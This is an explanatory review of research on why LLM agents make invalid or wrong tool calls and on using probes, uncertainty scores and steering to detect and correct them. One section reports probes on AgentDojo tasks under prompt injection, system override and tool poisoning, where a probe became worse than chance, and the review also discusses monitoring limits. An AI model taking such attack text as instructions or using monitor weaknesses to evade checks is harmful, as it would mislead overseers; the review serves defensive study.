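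In factual recall, once researchers know which part of the prompt matters, they can experiment by changing it, such as by swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. An action list may contain dozens of entries, so researchers can know that the list matters without knowing what to change in it. The agent might invent a search box because nothing on the list resembles one, because something does, or because the list is too long to copy from reliably. Aghzal and colleagues say that this leaves no clear way to intervene. However, their patching experiment didn't vary these properties. Researchers could do so by shortening the list, reordering it or adding a real search box, without needing access to the model's internal states.

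The part of the prompt that matters also varies from step to step. When the researchers added noise to the action list on steps where the agent had acted correctly, the agent often still named the right element. In about half of these steps, it had already used the same element earlier and could copy the name from its record of previous steps. The Eiffel Tower prompt, by contrast, names its subject only once. A researcher who averages over many steps could conclude that the list matters moderately, when it matters a great deal in some steps and hardly at all in others.

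### Looking for a matching pair of runs

Patching works best with two nearly identical prompts, but valid and hallucinated actions usually come from prompts with different websites, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by taking cases where the agent's first step was a valid action, removing that action from the list and running the agent again.

Aghzal and colleagues report that this produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the agent chose a different valid action. The two runs also diverged quickly. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52, where 1 means that both pages contain exactly the same words. They conclude that agents violate the assumption of stationarity, because there is no stable baseline for comparing runs.

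The evidence is convincing for comparisons across several steps. If an agent takes different actions in two runs, it will often be on different pages by the third step, so swapping internal states between the runs at that step would make little sense.

The objection about stationarity is less convincing for a single step, where it looks more like a practical difficulty than a fundamental barrier. Each of the 38% of cases in which the agent did hallucinate provides a pair of prompts that differ by one list entry, which is close to what patching requires. The other cases could be set aside, just as researchers who study factual recall discard cases that don't suit the method, such as facts the model doesn't know. Removing an entry does shift the position of everything after it, which makes the two runs harder to align. Comparing the pairs would also explain only why the agent invents an element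 when its preferred action is missing, which may differ from why it does so on an unaltered page.

### Predicting the error before the agent writes it

Probes gave a clearer result. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish hallucinated from valid actions at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector and the start of the element's name. They trained on 1,433 actions and tested on 356, with no task in both sets, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognizing a task. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, the probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.80. The probes did better at the two later points.

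Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has committed to the error before it starts writing. They say this violates temporal locality, the assumption that a model makes a decision when the decision becomes visible. In their view, the commitment may build up over several earlier steps.

An AUC of 0.80 doesn't establish that a decision has taken place. The probe may detect that an error is likely, for example because the page has no element that suits the task. It may also have learned to use the verdicts on the last few steps, which are included in the prompt, because agents often repeat failed actions. In the study of GPT-5 nano, Aghzal and colleagues attributed 10.4% of failures to the agent trying the same thing more than three times. A classifier trained on only the previous verdicts and the length of the page would show how much of the 0.80 comes from such clues.

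The later probes have a similar weakness. By the start of the selector, the agent had already written its sentence of reasoning and chosen between clicking and typing, so the probe could probably learn a good deal from the text alone. The signal at that point was already strong in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing.

Early signals aren't unique to agents either, since Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport as soon as it processes the name. The probe at the end of the prompt detects a comparable signal within one step of the agent's task. To show that a commitment grows over several steps, researchers would have to track the probe's score across steps and check that it rises before the error.

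### Steering away from the error

Steering fixed far more errors than adjusting components did. The researchers turned the weights of a probe into a direction that points from hallucinated actions toward valid ones, and added it to the residual stream h:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

h_new = h + αv

Here w contains the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of each dimension in the training data, and α is the strength of the steering. The division by σ is needed because the researchers trained the probe on rescaled states. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the start of the selector. With α = 40, it fixed 85% of hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would fix 277 of the 326 errors and break 47 valid actions. That would leave 96 errors, compared with 313 after the best adjustment of heads and MLP layers.

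Half that strength would be almost as good overall, leaving about 100 errors but breaking only about 21 valid actions. Stronger steering was harmful. At a strength of 60, it fixed only 49% of errors and broke 30% of valid actions, so total errors would rise to about 370. At 80, it broke nearly every valid action.

Steering at other points was less effective. At the end of the prompt, it fixed at most 41.5% of the errors. A probe could predict many errors before the agent wrote anything, but steering prevented more of them after the agent had written its reasoning and was about to choose an element.

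The 85% figure is fairly uncertain. It represents 35 of 41 hallucinated actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 93%. It is also the best result from 30 combinations of layer, position and strength, so it probably overstates the effect slightly, but not by nearly enough to explain the advantage over the component adjustments.

An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, so the agent may still click a real button that does nothing for the task, just as GPT-5 nano picked arbitrary numbers when it was unsure. The steering results don't show whether the agent completed more tasks. A program could also catch all of these errors by comparing the action with the list and prompting the agent to try again. Steering is therefore more useful here as evidence about the model than as a repair.

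Changing one direction, in one layer and at one point in the text, was enough to prevent most cases of the error. This shows that the direction influences whether the agent names a real element. It doesn't show which components produce the direction or what in the prompt activates it, as Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge. The result complicates their claim that the error is distributed, though many components may still contribute to it.

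### Changing the format of the list

Steering with the same direction worked less well when the researchers changed the format of the action list in the prompt. The original list was in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The new one was a numbered list with identical selectors, and the agent had to answer in the new format too. The researchers ran the same 300 tasks with the direction they had learned from the JSON version.

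| Steering strength | Errors fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Errors fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The probes also became substantially worse at predicting errors. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction mixes information about hallucination with information about the format. They treat this as violating another assumption, that a probe's training data matches the data it is later used on. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor agents, because developers often change prompt formats.

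Still, the direction kept about two thirds of its effect at a strength of 40, so it must represent more than the format. The researchers also trained the probe on a single format, so training didn't discourage it from relying on features specific to JSON. Training on several list formats might help, as training on several kinds of falsehood did for Ying and colleagues. Until someone tries this, the drop shows only that this probe was too narrow, and the model may still have a more general signal.

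### Sparse autoencoder features

The researchers tried a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that someone else had trained on the same Qwen model. It might have revealed what the agent was doing without labels, but it didn't help. From its 131,072 features, the researchers picked the ten whose activity differed most between hallucinated and valid actions. Most of these made the model more likely to write tokens unrelated to the error.

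The proposed explanation is again a mismatch in the data. An SAE learns features that are common in its training text, and Aghzal and colleagues argue that ordinary text contains little about keeping track of a goal, choosing a tool or following a plan over many steps. This is plausible, but they looked for features only in the last layer. They chose it because patching had its largest effect there, although a large effect in that layer was nearly inevitable. Their probes and steering worked best around layers 17 and 18, so those layers would have been more promising places to look.

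Work on robots suggests that better-matched training data can help. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained an SAE on the internal states of a robot's control model, recorded while the robot carried out tasks. Many of the features kept the same meaning in new episodes, including some that became active when the gripper was about to close on a bowl. This suggests that the poor result for the web agent may reflect the choice of SAE rather than a limit of the method, although the approach might not work as well on websites because a web agent's tasks are less repetitive than a robot's movements.

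### From one wrong action to a whole trajectory

Aghzal and colleagues argue that applying existing tools more carefully would not be enough. They accept that the tools can provide partial insights, as patching and probing did here, but argue that these insights fall short of an explanation someone could act on. They also argue that testing individual components becomes unmanageable when many components contribute.

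The experiment supports the claim that the insights are partial, because none of the tools explained why the agent invents one element and not another. It is weaker evidence that the insights are partial because the model is an agent. The component adjustments may have come too late in the action, the probe was used on only one format, and the SAE test covered only one layer. Researchers could remove these limits of the experiment without new methods.

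The study also covers only one model and one type of error, as Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge. They expect other agents to have the same difficulties, and they cite studies in which tool-calling agents fail because they choose the wrong tool and coding agents fail because they misdiagnose a bug early on. Those studies describe the agents' behavior but don't show what happens inside the models. A much stronger model may also fail for different reasons. If it can reliably copy a selector, an invalid action is more likely to result from a bad plan than from a copying error.

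A larger limitation is that the error is visible in a single action. The researchers could label 2,071 actions by checking them against a list, and they knew exactly which token to study. When an agent drifts away from its goal, or keeps pursuing an approach despite evidence that it isn't working, each action may be valid on its own. Researchers then have no obvious token to patch and no easy way to label actions for training a probe. Aghzal and colleagues class the invented elements as a trajectory-level failure, but they test one step at a time except when they compare diverging runs.

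Patching will probably work even less well on errors that develop over many steps than on this simple one, because it depends on comparable runs. Methods that use written reasoning may not have the same problem. This agent wrote only one short sentence before each action, but an agent that works for longer may state its mistaken assumption in plain text many steps before the failure. Resampling, which Bogdan and colleagues used to find the decisive sentence in a mathematics solution, could then be more useful than it would have been here. Testing this requires long runs in which researchers already know what caused the failure. The lack of such runs is one reason Aghzal and colleagues call for interpretability benchmarks built around agents.

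## Detecting wrong tool calls from a model's internal states

A program can catch an agent that tries to click an invented button by checking the list of available buttons. Many wrong tool calls would pass such a check. If a user asks about a 15-year loan and the agent calls the right calculator with a term of 30 years, the call is valid but the result is wrong. Probes like those that detect factual errors might catch this mistake too, although here the model only has to copy the term from the request, not recall it.

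### Reading the tokens of a call

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tested this on three open models acting as calculators and as finance, health, sustainability and shopping assistants. They used Glaive, a public dataset of conversations that include correct tool calls:

1. They removed the dataset's call from the conversation and had the model write its own.
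2. They labeled the model's call wrong if it named a different tool or if its arguments still differed after they had standardized the format.
3. From the last layer, they took the state at the first token of the tool's name, the average state over the arguments, and the state at the closing bracket.
4. They joined these three vectors and trained a small neural network to predict the label.

The labels need no human work, but a call that reaches the right result in a different way counts as wrong.

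Healy and colleagues tried ten ways of summarizing Qwen-7B's internal states, and the choice of tokens made almost no difference, with AUCs between 0.716 and 0.721. But on trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues found a much stronger signal at the exact answer than at other tokens. The closest equivalent in a tool call would be the wrong argument, which none of the ten methods singled out.

The researchers compared their probe with methods that run the model three times and flag a call when the runs disagree. In the table, recall is the share of wrong calls that a method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged calls that were wrong.

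| Model | Recall, probe | Recall, sampling | Precision, probe | Precision, sampling | Accuracy, probe | Accuracy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The paper's main comparison reports a higher recall for the probe, at 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.73 for Llama and 0.74 for Qwen, but these figures average over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the probe beat sampling only for Qwen, where two thirds of the calls it flagged as wrong were correct. Labeling every Qwen call correct would be right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the probe.

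Even these figures are uncertain. The paper describes holding out a fifth of the 2,411 calls for testing, but the results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all of them, so those results may include training data. The sampling figures for Llama also imply that about 24% of calls were wrong, compared with 43% in the probe's results, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same calls. The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs only one run of the model.

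### More models and more kinds of error

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They collected calls from 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. After excluding models that got too many calls wrong, they trained linear probes on the last token of each call to detect wrong calls. Most probes had an AUC above 0.80, and those on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models of about 8 billion. Probes on the middle and later layers worked better than probes on the last layer, which Healy and colleagues had used.

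The probes also detected kinds of error they hadn't been trained on. When Yeats and colleagues trained them on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, many still had AUCs above 0.75 on unnecessary calls, invented names and arguments of the wrong type. Probes trained on the second group did about as well on the first. This matters in practice because ordinary software can catch syntax errors, invented names and missing arguments, but would struggle to detect wrong values and unnecessary calls, which made up just over half of the errors in Llama 3.3 70B.

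An AUC above 0.80 still means many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes on the largest models also flagged about 34% of correct ones, and those on the smaller models flagged 50–60%. If 100 of 1,000 calls by a large model were wrong, the probe would catch 90 of them and also flag about 306 correct calls.

### Wrong calls or difficult requests?

A probe can do well by identifying requests that tend to cause errors, without detecting anything wrong with the call. Of the 750 BFCL requests, 600 involved Python and the rest Java or JavaScript. One of the largest models, watt-tool-70B, got 97% of the Python calls right but only 68% of the others. A rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript request would have an AUC of about 0.79 for this model. For the other three 70-billion-parameter models, the same calculation gives 0.68 to 0.77. Yeats and colleagues' probes could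 have learned this rule, and this might also explain some of the transfer between kinds of error.

On Python calls from the Glaive dataset, probes for five smaller models had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98. But when the researchers trained probes to detect wrong values on either Glaive or BFCL and tested them on the other, the best AUCs were 0.70 to 0.75. The probes probably detect something about wrong calls in general, though less than the results within one dataset suggest.

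Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in their own results in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged a model's internal states over a few example requests for each tool, then compared the states for new requests with these averages. Requests about equally close to two tools were more likely to lead to a wrong call, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 for three models. But nearly all the errors involved tool lists on which at least two tools had example requests. Checking only for that property, which requires no model, predicted errors with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the internal states gave an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

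The same issue arises when researchers predict whether an agent's whole run will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. In the paper's larger tests, such a predictor reached an AUC of 0.945. Monitors that used the early part of a run, including probes, scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task.

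Recognizing difficult requests still helps a system decide when to use a stronger model or ask a person. But a system that decides whether to block a particular call needs to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same request.

### Before the model writes the call

Some errors can be predicted before the model writes a tool call. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on MLP neurons in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes predicted unnecessary and missing calls from the end of the prompt alone, with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00. They detected wrong arguments from the finished call, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. Ke and colleagues also rebuilt Healy and colleagues' detector for one model. It scored 0.856, and their own scored 0.886.

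The near-perfect figures overstate how well the method would work in use. For unnecessary and missing calls, the researchers kept only prompts on which the model succeeded in all eight attempts or failed in all eight. This removed the borderline cases and meant that the probe had to identify prompts that cause errors rather than individual failed attempts. The choice of neurons also mattered little, since random sets of the same size detected errors almost as well.

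In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent what kind of help a request needs. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether fulfilling it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. On 920 test requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three answers right 92.5–94.8% of the time. When prompted to classify the requests themselves, the models got all three right only 54–69% of the time.

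The models may know more than they express, but the probes learned from 1,600 labeled requests, while each model saw only four examples and a written description of the categories. Some of the rules were also arbitrary, such as counting "find a hotel" as only looking something up even if the user plans to book. Classifiers that saw only the text of the request scored 83–86%, so most of the information was available in the wording.

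The probes had a larger advantage on requests with misleading wording. One such request asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, although the request itself gave the number. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, but the text classifiers' accuracy was only 36–39%. So the internal states contain information beyond surface cues. But none of the models called a tool, so the results don't show whether they use this information when they choose one.

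### What a cheap uncertainty score can do

Adding up the probabilities of a call's tokens on a logarithmic scale gives a simple measure of the model's uncertainty:

U = −Σ_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, x)

Here x is the prompt and y_i is the i-th token of the call. The score U is high when the model gave its own call a low probability. Computing U requires no labels, training or extra runs of the model. A probe requires labeled calls and access to internal states, and developers may have to retrain it whenever they change the model or the prompt format. If the probe isn't more accurate than U, there is little reason to use it for checking finished calls.

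Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested such scores on eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Across four kinds of BFCL request combined, U had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy, which required ten extra samples per request.

Sampling helps less with tool calls because the required format leaves the model little freedom. The average token in a call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. In one example, a model added an argument that didn't belong in the call. It was slightly less certain about that token, but the sampled calls all made the same mistake. Semantic entropy therefore found no disagreement, while U registered the drop in probability. (With more varied sampling and a better way of grouping equivalent calls, semantic entropy roughly matched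 U on requests the tools could answer.)

An AUC in this range can still be useful. Declining the 30% of requests that were most uncertain, as measured by a version of U that ignores tokens required by the syntax, raised accuracy on simple requests from just under 92% to 96%. When the model had to choose several calls from a longer list of tools, accuracy rose from 79% to 86%.

Probes don't consistently detect errors better than measures based on the model's output probabilities. Yeats and colleagues compared their probes with perplexity, a version of U that averages over tokens instead of summing. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for the largest, so the probes had a clear advantage mainly on the smaller models. Some of that advantage may come from the probes learning that Java requests often fail, which perplexity can't reflect because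 it isn't trained to predict errors. In Wu and colleagues' tests, comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names gave AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89, higher than their method based on internal states. But with only 10 to 19 errors per model, the difference was clear for just one of the three models.

### Ordinary runs and hostile instructions

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) compared probes with uncertainty scores on multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs and tested them on other tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three conditions in which hostile content tries to mislead the agent. They counted a step as wrong if its calls didn't match the benchmark's reference solution.

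The table compares the probes with the call's average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

| Condition | GLM 9B, probe | GLM 9B, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | Qwen2.5-14B, probe | Qwen2.5-14B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
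| System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 |

The AUC of 0.431 is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. A system that blocked the highest-scoring calls would tend to block correct calls and let wrong ones through. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.569, but an operator would have to know that this kind of attack was under way. With only 309 calls, the probe may have been uninformative rather than reliably backwards. The attack hardly affected entropy.

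Hostile content doesn't always hurt a probe. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe did slightly better under the other two attacks than in ordinary runs.

Entropy scored higher than the probe in all twelve comparisons in the table, but most of the differences could be due to chance. Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons, covering three models, four conditions, three uncertainty scores and two measures of accuracy. After a correction for the few that would look significant by luck in that many tests, six differences remained significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. A second statistical method found 22 significant differences.

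The experiment also put the probe at a disadvantage. The probe read the last layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written the call, while entropy was computed from the call itself. The researchers had only 1,027 training examples across all three models and, where possible, trained a separate probe for each step of a task. Yeats and colleagues' results suggest that a probe reading the finished call from a middle layer might have done better.

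### What a probe can add

A probe that detects wrong tool calls no better than an uncertainty score does may be measuring the same thing less efficiently. The last layer's state determines the probabilities of the next token, so a probe trained on that state could learn to estimate the model's uncertainty. Such a probe wouldn't show that the model represents its mistake in any way beyond this uncertainty.

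Combining a probe with an uncertainty score is a better test, because a probe with a mediocre AUC can still catch errors that the score misses. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports this test for a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding internal states to a detector based on the models' outputs raised the AUC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The gains were 0.004 or less on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output-based detector was already nearly perfect. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), also on question answering, weaker signals correctly classified a third to a half of the cases that a detector based on internal states got wrong. Even so, combining signals raised the AUC by only about 0.02 on new sets of simple questions. Gains for tool calls could differ.

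Probes have a clearer advantage when the agent makes no call. In 311 of the 4,147 steps that Bhandari and Lingthep studied, the agent should have called a tool but didn't. The researchers left these steps out of the comparison because token entropy is undefined for them. A probe at the end of the prompt can still score them, and Ke and colleagues' results suggest that missing calls are among the easiest errors to predict this way.

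Uncertainty scores taken partway through long research tasks are also of limited use for predicting failure, in part because agents often abandon one line of search and try another (*Last Step Matters*, 2026). Probes therefore have more room to improve on these scores, but the early probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on repeated runs of the same task were barely better than guessing.

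## Correcting wrong tool calls by changing internal states

Two of the groups that read tool choices from a model's internal states also tried to change those choices by steering. At the end of the prompt, Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tools' average internal states:

h_new = h + α(h̄_target − h̄_source)

In a test with a list of 15 invented tools, steering made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters name the target tool for 56–78% of tool pairs. Most of the targets didn't suit the request, so the experiment tested whether steering can control the choice of tool rather than whether it can correct a wrong one. At the last layer, steering did little more than choose the first token of the tool's name, so it could never turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, which starts with the same token. In the middle layers, it did more than raise the score of the target's name.

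Ke and colleagues tried to correct errors with PRISMS, a method that steers a model only when a detector predicts that it will make an unnecessary tool call or omit a needed one. Across six models, PRISMS reduced unnecessary calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and, when a tool was needed, raised the share of correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1%.

Both methods derive their directions from example requests. Developers rename tools and rewrite their descriptions, so a useful correction has to keep working when they do.

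### The same tool under a different name

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by changing the tool list while keeping the user's request the same. They used about 1,000 requests, each with a list of at most ten tools that included one correct tool. One request asked for the exchange rate from euros to dollars on January 1, 2022, for which the correct tool was `currency_conversion.get_rate`. Each request appeared in six configurations:

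1. Standard: the tool keeps its original name, description and arguments.
2. New name: the tool becomes `fx_historical_lookup`, with the same description.
3. New description: the name stays, but the description refers to a "foreign exchange mid-market reference rate".
4. New argument names: `from_currency` becomes `source_unit`, for example, and `date` becomes `temporal_ref`.
5. All three changes together.
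6. Distractors: the original tool stays, and the list gains two or three tools with similar names and different functions, such as `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast`.

Renaming the correct tool raised the rate of wrong selections from 22.7% to 50.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.4% to 47.5% in Qwen3.5 9B. Stronger models made fewer errors, but the change affected them too. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with written reasoning switched off, rose from 3.9% to 19.6%.

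These changes were demanding because the new names shared no meaningful words with the old ones, and some were vague, such as `msg_dispatch` for a tool that sends email. A wrong selection could be a call to an unlisted tool, which is easy to catch, or a call to a listed tool such as `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, which returns the current rate instead of the 2022 rate.

The researchers then applied five existing fixes, all trained or calibrated on the standard configuration. Three retrain the model, and the other two are PRISMS and LinSteer, the steering method from Wu and colleagues. The table shows error rates for Llama 3.1 8B. In the two configurations with new argument names, the rates include calls to the right tool with wrong arguments.

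| Configuration | No fix | LinSteer | PRISMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.7% | 15.1% | 15.8% |
| New name | 50.4% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| New description | 31.5% | 33.7% | 32.9% |
| New argument names | 46.1% | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| All three changes | 59.6% | 63.1% | 62.2% |
| Distractors | 38.0% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| Average | 41.4% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

The three training methods showed the same pattern, as did all five fixes on Qwen. Qi and colleagues report that, on average, the fixes reduced errors by 8.0 percentage points in the standard configuration and increased them by a total of 13.5 points across the five changed configurations, or about 2.7 points per configuration.

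The average over all six configurations rose by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the fix and the model, and for PRISMS the rise could be due to chance. This average gives every configuration equal weight. If a fix gains 8.0 points in the standard configuration and loses 2.7 in each of the others, the gains and losses cancel out when about a quarter of an agent's calls use the standard configuration. A developer whose tools rarely change could therefore still benefit. The test also leaves out PRISMS's main strength. PRISMS is meant to prevent unnecessary calls, but every list contained a suitable tool, so the model had no occasion to make them.

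Corrections could also cause errors on related requests. The researchers built 120 pairs of requests that shared a tool list but needed different tools, such as one for the capital of Brazil and one for its largest city. Depending on the fix and the model, 37–50% of successful corrections to one request led to a new error on the other. Total errors still fell. With LinSteer, for instance, Llama's errors on the 240 requests fell from 103 to 90.

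### Habitual tool choices

Qi and colleagues attribute these errors to habit: a model tends to call a tool by a particular name, whatever the list contains. To measure the habit, they removed the tool list, had the model write a call ten times and counted how often it used its favorite name:

S(q) = max_t n_t(q) / 10

Here n_t(q) is the number of calls that named tool t in response to request q. A model that writes `get_weather` in seven of the ten calls has a habit strength of 0.7. Over 300 requests, six models had average habit strengths ranging from 0.61 to 0.78. The researchers measured habits for argument names similarly, by giving the model a tool's name but not its list of arguments.

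The next comparison used two versions of each list. In one, the correct tool had the name that the model preferred, and in the other it had a different name and a reworded description. With the preferred name, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly about 5–6% of the time, however strong the habit. With the different name, its error rate rose from 18.3% in the fifth of requests with the weakest habits to 79.0% in the fifth with the strongest. Vague names can't easily explain this increase, since they should cause errors whether or not the model has a strong habit. They may explain some of the errors made when habits were weak.

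Habit was much less closely related to wrong argument values. This makes sense, because a habit of calling an argument `date` doesn't determine which date the model enters.

Before the model wrote its call, a linear probe at layer 20 of 32 in Llama could distinguish lists that matched the model's habit from lists that conflicted with it 87% of the time. Among the conflicting lists, the probe's score predicted wrong selections with an AUC of 0.84.

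The probe might have detected only that a name was unfamiliar, so the researchers added a control. For example, if the model preferred `fetch_weather_info`, they tested two new names: `retrieve_weather_data`, which has a similar meaning, and `geo_obs_historical`, which has a conflicting one. Both kinds of new name differed from the preferred name by about the same number of characters. Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for preferred names, 0.41 for new names with a similar meaning and 0.81 for conflicting names. Novelty therefore accounts for only part of the score. But names like `geo_obs_historical` also describe the tool less clearly, and the probe may respond to that as well.

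### Tool habits and memorized facts

When a prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that statement competes with the model's memorized answer, "Paris". A habitual tool choice resembles that memorized answer. Removing the tool list is like asking where the tower is without the false statement, since both show what the model produces from its training alone.

The two cases also differ. "Paris" is correct whatever the prompt contains, whereas a habitual tool name is correct only if it appears on the current list. Factual recall also starts from a subject's name, while a tool habit depends on the whole request. Qi and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they didn't trace the habit to particular MLP layers or attention heads. Their results suggest that the same kind of mechanism may operate in both settings but don't show that the same components are involved.

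The strongest evidence that habit contributes to the errors comes from an experiment on LinSteer. The researchers compared Llama's internal states for requests with strong and weak habits and took the difference as a habit direction d, scaled to length one. They then split the steering vector v into a part along d and a remainder:

v_habit = (v·d)d

v_rest = v − v_habit

| What they added | Change in errors, standard configuration | Change in errors, average of all six |
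|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −7.6 points | +0.7 points |
| Habit part only | −2.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Remainder only | −4.7 points | −0.5 points |

The remainder of the vector kept about three fifths of the improvement in the standard configuration and no longer raised the average error rate. On the paired requests, the share of corrections that caused a new error fell from 38.3% to 12.3%. So LinSteer apparently worked partly by strengthening habits that happened to suit the standard names. Across all five fixes and both models, the fixes that strengthened habits more also raised the average error rate more (rank correlation 0.96). But the researchers split the vector for only one method and one model.

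### Redirecting attention to the list

Qi and colleagues' own remedy, EscapeGuard, makes the model attend more strongly to the tool list when the probe detects a conflict. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score z, which determines how much the head attends to it. If the probe's conflict score P exceeds a threshold τ, EscapeGuard raises the scores of the tokens in the tools' names and descriptions, over a few layers:

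z_new = z + λ(P − τ)/(1 − τ)

The researchers set τ to 0.6 and λ to 1.8. A conflict score of 0.8 therefore adds 0.9, which makes the weight on each of these tokens about 2.5 times as large relative to the rest of the prompt. Once the model has named a tool, EscapeGuard raises attention to that tool's arguments instead.

EscapeGuard reduced wrong selections in Llama 3.1 8B from 22.7% to 7.5% in the standard configuration and from 50.4% to 8.6% when the correct tool had a new name. The average over all six configurations fell from 41.4% to 17.2%. On the paired requests, total errors fell from 103 to 15. When no tool on the list was suitable, EscapeGuard reduced wrong calls from 41.3% to 29.6%.

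The comparison with the five earlier fixes is tilted in EscapeGuard's favor, because only its probe had been trained on lists with renamed tools. A fairer comparison is with RoTTuning, an earlier method that trains the model on altered tool names. RoTTuning lowered Llama's average error rate by 5.6 points, while EscapeGuard lowered it by 24.2. RoTTuning also made errors more common with new descriptions and distractors. EscapeGuard's advantage therefore doesn't come only from having seen renamed tools.

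EscapeGuard may not work for exactly the reason the researchers give. The full method lowered the average error rate for Llama and Qwen from about 40% to 16.4%, but raising attention to random tokens in the prompt still lowered it to 23.9%, about two thirds of the improvement. Tool definitions probably make up much of these prompts, so many of the random tokens may have come from the tool list anyway. Applying the method in other layers lowered the error rate to 23.1%. The choice of tokens and layers evidently helps, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on getting either exactly right.

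Still, the result fits the work on competing facts, where attention also influenced which answer the model gave. Attending to the list has limits, though, because a model can read that a tool expects Fahrenheit and still fail to convert the temperature. When the researchers changed a tool's units or the format of its arguments, EscapeGuard made invalid calls less common but barely reduced wrong values, from 12.8% to 12.1% in Llama. The experiments covered only single requests, not tasks in which one wrong call affects the next.

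### From a wrong action to the right one

Before choosing a tool, an agent has to decide whether to call one at all. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied this decision with four options: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. A model that abandons one wrong action can then switch to another wrong one, which couldn't happen with only two options. Their framework, SAKIKO, therefore records which action the model switches to and whether steering makes correct decisions wrong.

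The main experiment concerned requests that a model should have declined but answered with a tool call. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the internal state that accompanies this error. When the classifier detected that state, they reran the request and steered an earlier layer in a direction chosen to favor declining over calling a tool.

Qwen3-8B made this error on 87 test requests. The classifier flagged 72 of them, and steering changed the model's decision on 52. In 38 cases, the model now correctly declined, and in 14 it switched to another wrong action. Li and Li calculate two measures from these counts:

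- Hit rate = 38 / 52 = 0.73
- Target gain = (38 − 14) / 87 = 0.276

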